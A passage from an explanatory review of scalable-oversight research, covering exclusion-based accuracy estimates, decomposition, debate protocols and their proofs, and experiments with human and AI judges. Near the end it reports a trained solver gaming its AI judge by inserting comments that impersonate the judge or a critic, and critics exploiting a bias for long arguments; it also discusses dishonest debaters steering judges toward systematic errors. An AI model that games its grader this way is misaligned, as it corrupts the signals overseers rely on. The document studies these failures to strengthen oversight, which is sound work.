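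Both methods can carry mistakes from one round of training to the next. If a person wrongly accepts that the battery trials apply to the city, developers train the model on that mistake, and the model may repeat it when it answers later subquestions.

### Experts who can only rule out an answer

Some questions don't split into easier ones, and no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this.

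The method requires multiple-choice questions and a specialist for each option. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is right. A "yes" gives the full answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

Let *K* be the number of options and *A* the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *A*, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in *K* − 1 chance that this is the excluded one. The model therefore picks the excluded option at the rate

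*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*

With four options, excluding one wrong option exposes a third of the model's mistakes on average. If the model picks the excluded option 10 per cent of the time, it is wrong about 30 per cent of the time and right about 70 per cent. Yin and colleagues give the model's accuracy as (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), where *K* is the number of options and *q* is the rate at which the model avoids the excluded one. In this example, that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

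An exclusion contains less information than a full answer. To match the precision of full answers, an auditor needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many exclusions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is 3.9 times as many in this example. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20 per cent of the time, the auditor would need 71 times as many.

The method also assumes that each specialist can recognise their own option when it is right. If so, the specialists together already know the answer to every question. With four options, asking them in turn until the answer is clear takes 2.25 consultations on average. If the model is 70 per cent accurate, 1,000 of these consultations give a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Asking one random specialist about each of 1,000 questions, and using both the "yes" and "no" replies, gives the same margin. Random questioning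 is more precise only if the model's accuracy is above 70 per cent. Its main advantage is that each question needs only one specialist, which matters when specialists are hard to bring together. It does not extend oversight to questions the specialists couldn't answer between them.

The estimate also depends on how people choose the exclusions. If specialists rule out the most obviously wrong options, the model will usually avoid those options too, and its accuracy will look too high. Mistakes by specialists tend to make its accuracy look too low. If 2 per cent of exclusions rule out the right answer, a model with 70 per cent accuracy will appear to have about 66 per cent.

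Yin and colleagues created their exclusions from answer keys, so their experiments test the mathematics but not how well specialists would do. On a set of medical abstracts, they estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8 per cent using exclusions and 70.4 per cent using full answers. They also used exclusions to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the agents it found outperformed manually designed ones on three benchmarks. For each search method, they tried two ways of scoring with exclusions and reported the better result.

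The report on buses has no list of four possible verdicts, so the method can't grade it as a whole. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be turned into a choice from a list. When a large computer system fails, for example, each engineer may be able to say whether the fault lies in their own component.

### Judgement calls and shared errors

Nobody can look up whether the battery trials apply to this city. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that decomposition often leaves questions like this. The paper is about plans to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. Much of that research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

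One of its examples is an experiment on a model in which researchers have deliberately planted a flaw to study it. A person must decide how relevant the result is to whether a different, more capable model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Experts may disagree, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly.

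The paper accepts that decomposition still helps if the subquestions are easier to judge than the original question, but says it is unknown how often this is true in alignment research. Evidence from law is somewhat encouraging. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, checks whether each cited law exists, whether the report represents it faithfully, and whether it applies to the issue. People can answer the first question using a database. The other two require interpretation, but two experts disagreed in only a small number of cases, and the scores based on their labels had a kappa of 0.93. Decomposition can therefore leave questions that require interpretation but still produce consistent answers. However, those answers may be wrong if the experts share a mistaken assumption, and lawyers have much more practice at applying laws to cases than anyone has at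 predicting how future AI systems will behave.

A further objection is that the answers may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model initially seems as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and provide no evidence. In that case the chance of scheming is still 50 per cent, so the overall risk is about 5 per cent, or 50 times higher. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would not reduce it below 5 per cent.

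Papers written by AI agents are especially likely to share errors, because the agents may share weights and training data. Their human reviewers may share biases too. Decomposition can hide shared errors, since a person who checks only one paper doesn't see that the others depend on the same assumption.

One option is to add a question about shared assumptions. The paper suggests that Bayesian belief networks could help. These are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, with probabilities attached, and engineers sometimes use them to assess the safety of complex systems. However, they only include dependencies that someone has noticed, and comparing papers in pairs can miss relationships among larger groups.

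The paper also suggests giving people less evidence to combine. An AI agent would produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, and the new studies would score well if a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check these few studies more thoroughly than the full body of research. But the score rewards preserving the original conclusions, including wrong ones, so the new studies could repeat an error shared by all the old ones.

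Both objections matter less for everyday grading. If the electric buses cost more than the report predicted, the city will find out and can stop buying them. The paper agrees that repeated testing corrects mistakes in most fields. Its argument is strongest where a single wrong approval could do irreversible harm. In those cases, neither more subquestions nor close agreement between experts would be enough.

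Sandwiching could show how serious these problems are. The paper proposes tests on questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and on research completed after a model's training data ended, where the outcome is known. Non-experts could estimate the outcome from a set of studies that share a flaw, with and without decomposition. The test should measure their confidence as well as their accuracy, because people with AI help in the 2022 trial were almost certain of many wrong answers.

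## Debate: the rules and what has been proved

Decomposition leaves people with many small questions to answer, and a mistake on one of them can change the verdict. Debate uses a second AI model to find the question that the verdict depends on, so a person has to answer only that one.

The method comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model won, for example by choosing the one that said the most useful true thing. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

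After training, a model can give its answer without a debate. People also don't have to judge every training debate, because developers can train a reward model to predict the human judges' decisions. The reward model is then the AI judge for most of the debates, and people have to check it like any other AI judge.

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one model says Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks like the better answer because it sounds warmer. The first model then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it predicts will change the judge's mind. The models follow a single line of argument instead of listing every fact about beaches, prices and weather, and switching to Hawaii halfway through counts as conceding.

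All this depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, a model's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

### From a count of primes to a single number

Papers on debate usually call the two models Alice and Bob. One example in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how a debate narrows. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but Alice claims there are 19. The rules require Alice to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, and Alice has to split that one too.

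| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | |

After six splits, the only question left is whether 51 is prime. It isn't, because 3 × 17 = 51. The judge has added six pairs of small numbers and checked one number, without counting any primes. A range of a billion numbers would need only 30 splits. If Alice had claimed 18 and given correct counts throughout, Bob would have lost, because he would have had no wrong half to point to.

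### What a limited judge can decide

To work out how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a computer program *H* whose running time may grow as a polynomial of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, but not exponentially.

On its own, such a program can solve the problems in the class that computer scientists call P. If a single model supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the program can also settle problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as in a sudoku. A reply from a second model extends the range again. Alice wins a debate of two statements about a question *q* if

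∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

which means that some statement *x* convinces the judge whatever reply *y* Bob gives. Each further statement adds another step of this kind. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. They include perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. That fits experience, since a novice who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end.

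According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent, reaches the larger class NEXP.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check, and that debaters can't falsify the evidence they reveal. A debate can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy, and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The result is valuable because it shows that a weak judge need not limit what people can supervise, provided the debaters are strong enough.

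### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could find the wrong half every time because counting primes up to 64 is easy. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a harder case, which she called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes an argument that both models know is flawed, but neither can find the flaw.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains obfuscation with an example from cryptography. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each several hundred digits long. A standard test quickly shows that the product isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and the product into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which.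 Alice then splits the interval he chooses into ten more, and Bob has to guess again.

The judge can't treat Bob's failure as proof that Alice is right, or Alice's vague argument as proof of a lie. If the number were prime, an honest Alice could make the same claims and Bob would fail in the same way. In this example the judge could run the standard test and ignore the debate, but a person deciding whether a 60-page safety report is sound has no such test. The problem also arose without prompting in Barnes's experiments.

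### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which works for debaters with limited computing power. Alice has to write out the complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge, so she can't hide a flaw inside a claim that nobody could unpack. Bob then looks for a bad step, and a person needs to judge only one step.

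The burden falls on the models. If Alice had written a large change to a computer program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. An argument in which each claim rests on ten others has a million claims six levels down, and Alice would have to write all of them. A debate that splits claims as it goes avoids this because it follows only one path through the argument.

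### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, again splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and the next round is about that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

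Alice scores points for correctly saying whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she scores more when the error is bigger. Before the last round, Bob's error is the difference between each estimate and the value implied by his probabilities for the next set of subclaims. Alice also scores if Bob's first estimate favours her answer. The available points increase each round, so if Bob lies early, he eventually loses more than he gained from the lie.

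Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for her overall claim to hold. Both models know that one subclaim is false, but not which one. Bob can say that the overall claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a 99 per cent chance of being true. If Alice challenges his estimate for one subclaim, that subclaim is probably true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

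Unfortunately, Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument with 100 true subclaims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small doubts about its parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. When all 100 subclaims must be true, *ρ* is 100, so a 1 per cent doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Now suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. Here *ρ* is only 4, and the same doubt about each study leaves at most a 4 per cent doubt about the conclusion.

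Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect to win against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol can therefore reject a correct but unstable argument, which is safer than accepting a false one.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proof's bound on this factor grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a step, from 512 with three subclaims to about a billion with ten. The example with 100 subclaims shows why the tactic works, but the proof is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

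The first version of the main theorem was also wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. Anyone who plans to rely on such proofs for safety should allow for mistakes like this, which are much harder to notice than a failed experiment.

### Checking subclaims at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob first checks how easily errors in those answers could change the conclusion. If they could change it too easily, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate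 moves to it. A person judges the last subclaim the debate reaches.

Suppose a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has at least a 26 per cent chance of finding one of her mistakes by picking from the 66 at random. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2 per cent, so he would reject that argument as too sensitive.

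The limit on sensitivity is again *ρ*. (Its technical name is fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.) If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρ* in each round. After *d* rounds, therefore,

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/*ρ*ᵈ

With *ρ* at 4 and three rounds, a dishonest Alice loses at least one debate in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would mean judging about 970,000 subclaims. The number of debates needed still rises steeply with the number of rounds, and with ten rounds, the same chance of catching the lie could take about three million debates.

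This protocol's guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a good response to any dishonest strategy Alice settles on, but the response depends on her strategy (a Stackelberg equilibrium). In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. The new guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas the earlier one holds on average over many questions, so dishonesty could still be the better strategy on some of them. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test that prediction.

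They also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument. Any method needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ human judgements if it treats people as a black box, meaning that it uses their verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. They therefore call the protocol instance-optimal. A debater can still reduce the number of judgements by finding a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion.

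### How much a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate a judge needs to see. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of the right verdict.

This number can be very small. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If every step were right, the final answer would be too, so a false answer means there is at least one wrong step for Bob to point to. The judge reads which step Bob means and checks it. Identifying one step in a million takes 20 bits, and checking it takes three more, one for its result and one for each of its two inputs. A calculation with a thousand times as many steps needs only 10 more bits.

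The paper proves that this works for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about that logarithm, even if it chooses at random what to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 bits of reading, however complex the problem. That is optimistic for hard problems, because 20 is the minimum and the proof allows several times as many. If a full check of the debate took *n*² steps for a question of *n* bits, their method would need about 43 bits for a million-bit question, which is still very little.

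These figures again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know where the error is. We don't yet know whether models with limited power could keep the reading this short. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob doesn't know where the error is, and people may have to judge hundreds of final claims. Bits are also a poor measure of a person's time. Checking one step of a calculation takes seconds, but deciding whether the patients in a trial resemble the patients in a particular hospital could take an afternoon.

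### When the judge is wrong

All these proofs assume that the judge is right about the final claim. The later papers model human judgement as an oracle, a source that always gives the correct answer.

Suppose that people make random mistakes and wrongly reject 5 per cent of true final claims. Over the 190 debates in the earlier example, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least once, so a single loss would no longer prove that Alice had lied. People would have to work out whether Alice was losing more often than their own mistakes could explain, which would require knowing their error rate quite precisely.

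Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards them. In the example with primes, Alice had to pass off one non-prime as prime, and chose 51, which looks prime. A judge might rule out 1 and every multiple of 2 or 5 except 2 and 5 themselves, and accept everything else as prime. This judge is right about 55 of the 64 numbers, but Alice wins by choosing one of the other nine. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how often a dishonest debater can win.

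*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just on typical ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, and that even trained judges give too much weight to the first figure they hear and make mistakes in statistical reasoning. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate doesn't help judges below a minimum level of ability.

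Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries could reduce the danger. If five of seven jurors know how to test for multiples of 3, the majority will reject 51 even if the other two accept it. The general argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than one person if voters are each right more often than not and err independently.

A jury's vote, like that of a panel of AI judges, doesn't correct a mistake that most members share. If each juror has only a 30 per cent chance of judging a claim correctly, a majority of seven is right 13 per cent of the time, and a larger jury does worse. A dishonest debater would look for such claims, and there may be many of them when the jurors are AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites research on more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60 per cent of the time on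 some benchmarks.

Voudouris and colleagues leave several questions about juries open, including how much weight to give to jurors' confidence, whether jurors should discuss a debate before they vote, and whether people and AI models should serve on the same jury.

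## Debate in experiments with human and model judges

The proofs about debate assume a judge who gets the final question right. Experiments test debate with real judges, who are people in some studies and AI models in others.

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge for an assigned answer. The judge can sometimes question the consultant, but nobody argues the other side. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF. The consultant is as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time.

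Consultancy is fairly easy to beat when the model is assigned the answer it argues for. In open consultancy, the model instead argues for the answer it would have given anyway. If that answer is right 80 per cent of the time, a judge who always accepts it also scores 80 per cent, so debate must score higher than that to be worth using.

Early results were mixed. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about a long story. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but GPT-4 was not a good enough debater to help. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped both human and AI judges when the story was hidden. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably beat having the judge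 answer without a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the early gains came from debaters passing evidence to the judge rather than from better checking. A 2023 attempt to train models as debaters did not make judges much more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

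### People judging unfamiliar claims

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments in which people made 507 decisions. They wanted topics that most people know little about but that have checkable answers, so they wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

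Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the debate about supersonic flights, one side pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't work. About half the participants started with a false belief about the whole topic, for example that no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever existed.

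| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

Of the 23 people who changed their answer after a debate, 19 went from wrong to right. After consultancy, in which people heard only one side, 34 changed their answer, but 18 of them went from right to wrong. People in consultancy became more confident but not more accurate.

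The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028) but modest. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 92 people could easily have reached its final score of 57.6 per cent by guessing. The difference between the final debate and consultancy scores could also be due to chance. The best evidence for debate is that it corrected many more people than it misled. Even so, among people who started with a false belief about the topic, only 44 per cent chose the right statement after the debate, up from 20 per cent.

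Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their experiment doesn't establish this. People read a debate on one question and then answered a different one. They scored 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The paper points out that this is almost the same as the score after an ordinary debate. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment could have missed a large difference.

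Combining several people's verdicts produced the highest human accuracy. After collecting the data, the researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it (*p* = 0.028). The votes come from the same experiments, so this result doesn't independently confirm that debate works. The groups improved by 19.4 percentage points and the individuals in them by an average of 13, so voting accounts for about a third of the groups' gain.

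Discussion did not help in the same way. When people in another experiment read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for up to ten minutes, their accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Adding two AI models to the discussion didn't make a significant difference either. It therefore seems better to have jurors vote separately and to give confident jurors more weight, which is a first answer to two of the questions about juries that Voudouris, Witte and Akata left open.

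A judge's confidence after a debate could also help decide which verdicts to review. In the debate and group experiments together, 61 per cent of people's judgements were right. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements reached that level.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight AI models. The five commercial models knew most of the answers already, and debate changed their accuracy in different directions:

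| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Only the change for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. All three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

The paper's title says that humans correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. That describes how the judges changed, not how accurate they were. After the debates, the commercial models were right 79 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for people, so one of these models would be the better choice of judge for these questions. The models probably did better because the facts were in their training data, and their advantage may disappear on questions that nobody has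 answered yet.

To study AI judges that start out wrong, the researchers instructed the models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it. When it was instructed to hold the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent. Debate pushed it slightly further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4 to 20 per cent when given the false belief. These results are hard to apply to real mistakes because the prompt told the judge both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

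Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones. In panels of three copies of Claude, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 26 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 per cent. The judges in these mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

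### When a critic helps an AI judge

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information that it lacks. Elasky and colleagues tried to specify more precisely when debate helps, using AI models in every role. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a grid puzzle from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A critic, run on the same model as the proposer, decided for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

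The researchers used macro-F1 to measure the judge's performance. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem for itself:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own check, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
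| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's argument as a claim to check. For example, if a critic says that a particular input would make a program fail, the judge can find out whether this is right by working through the program with that input. The judge learns very little from merely noting that the critic disagrees. In the last two pairings, judges merely noted disagreement more often when there was a critic.

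A judge doesn't need to be good at solving the problems itself to benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles on its own but gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 per cent of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

Where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the rate at which they rejected correct ones. Reducing wrong acceptances is the more useful improvement if the verdicts serve as rewards in training.

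Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. One independent critique therefore seems to be enough for grading a single answer. The debates in the theory, by contrast, rely on many rounds to narrow a dispute to one small claim.

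Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the three successful pairings are also the most capable. In June 2026, the researchers added a mathematics setting and revised the condition in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). They now say that debate beats consultancy when the judge is above a certain level of capability. If so, debate may fail the weakest judges, who need help most. The earlier condition is easier to apply, because a developer with a set of labelled answers can test whether the critic beats the judge and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

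### Letting the models settle their disagreement

Another option is to ask less of the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested one such method, *disagreement resolution*, using only AI models. Two models worked together to find the crux of their disagreement, such as a premise or a step in the reasoning, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn. In the paper's version of debate, both models had to defend their first answer for five turns.

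The researchers selected 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges:

| How the judge reached its answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| After reading separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
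| After the models worked together | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *For comparison: accepting every answer from the better model* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Working together beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but for the first pair of models it did slightly worse than giving the judge two separate arguments. The last row is a bigger problem for the method, because someone who knew that Claude was usually better than GPT-4o, and Kimi better than GLM, could have accepted all of the better model's answers without using a judge.

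The judge contributed very little. The two models nearly always agreed, and when they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the models agree on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and warn of "agreement traps" in which both settle on a wrong answer. Debate at least gives each model a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate also seems to work better with stronger judges. With the most capable judges they tried, it scored about 3 points higher than having the models work together.

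### Training against a fixed judge

Carro, Elasky and Jiang all tested models that had finished training, whereas Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train them. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that training rewards debaters for persuading a judge that usually stays the same throughout, so strong debaters may find ways to exploit it.

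Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, again with AI models in every role. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right, and its verdicts were the only source of reward apart from penalties for format and length. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

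In the version without a critic, the judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of "correct" verdicts. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments, and later almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

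With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before for much longer. The solver reached a slightly higher accuracy and held it. Kenton and colleagues compare the peaks with a ceiling, which is the accuracy the same model reached when the correct answers determined its reward. The performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes. Here the baseline is training without a critic:

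(debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The share of the gap closed makes the improvement sound larger than it is, because debate added only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Small errors also change this share a lot when the gap is narrow. If the ceiling had been one point lower, the same gain would have closed 57 per cent of the gap.

In another way, the figure is unfair to debate, because it compares both methods at their peaks, which only someone with the correct answers could identify. A developer without those answers would probably keep training past the baseline's peak, when the model was already getting worse. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak.

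The improvement required longer training, partly because half of each batch trained the critic and partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

### Why critics needed a word limit

In the first runs with a critic, its replies grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A critic that wins whether the solution is right or wrong is useless for training, because the solver gets the same low reward either way and so receives no signal for improving its mathematics.

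Kenton and colleagues fixed this by deducting reward from critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

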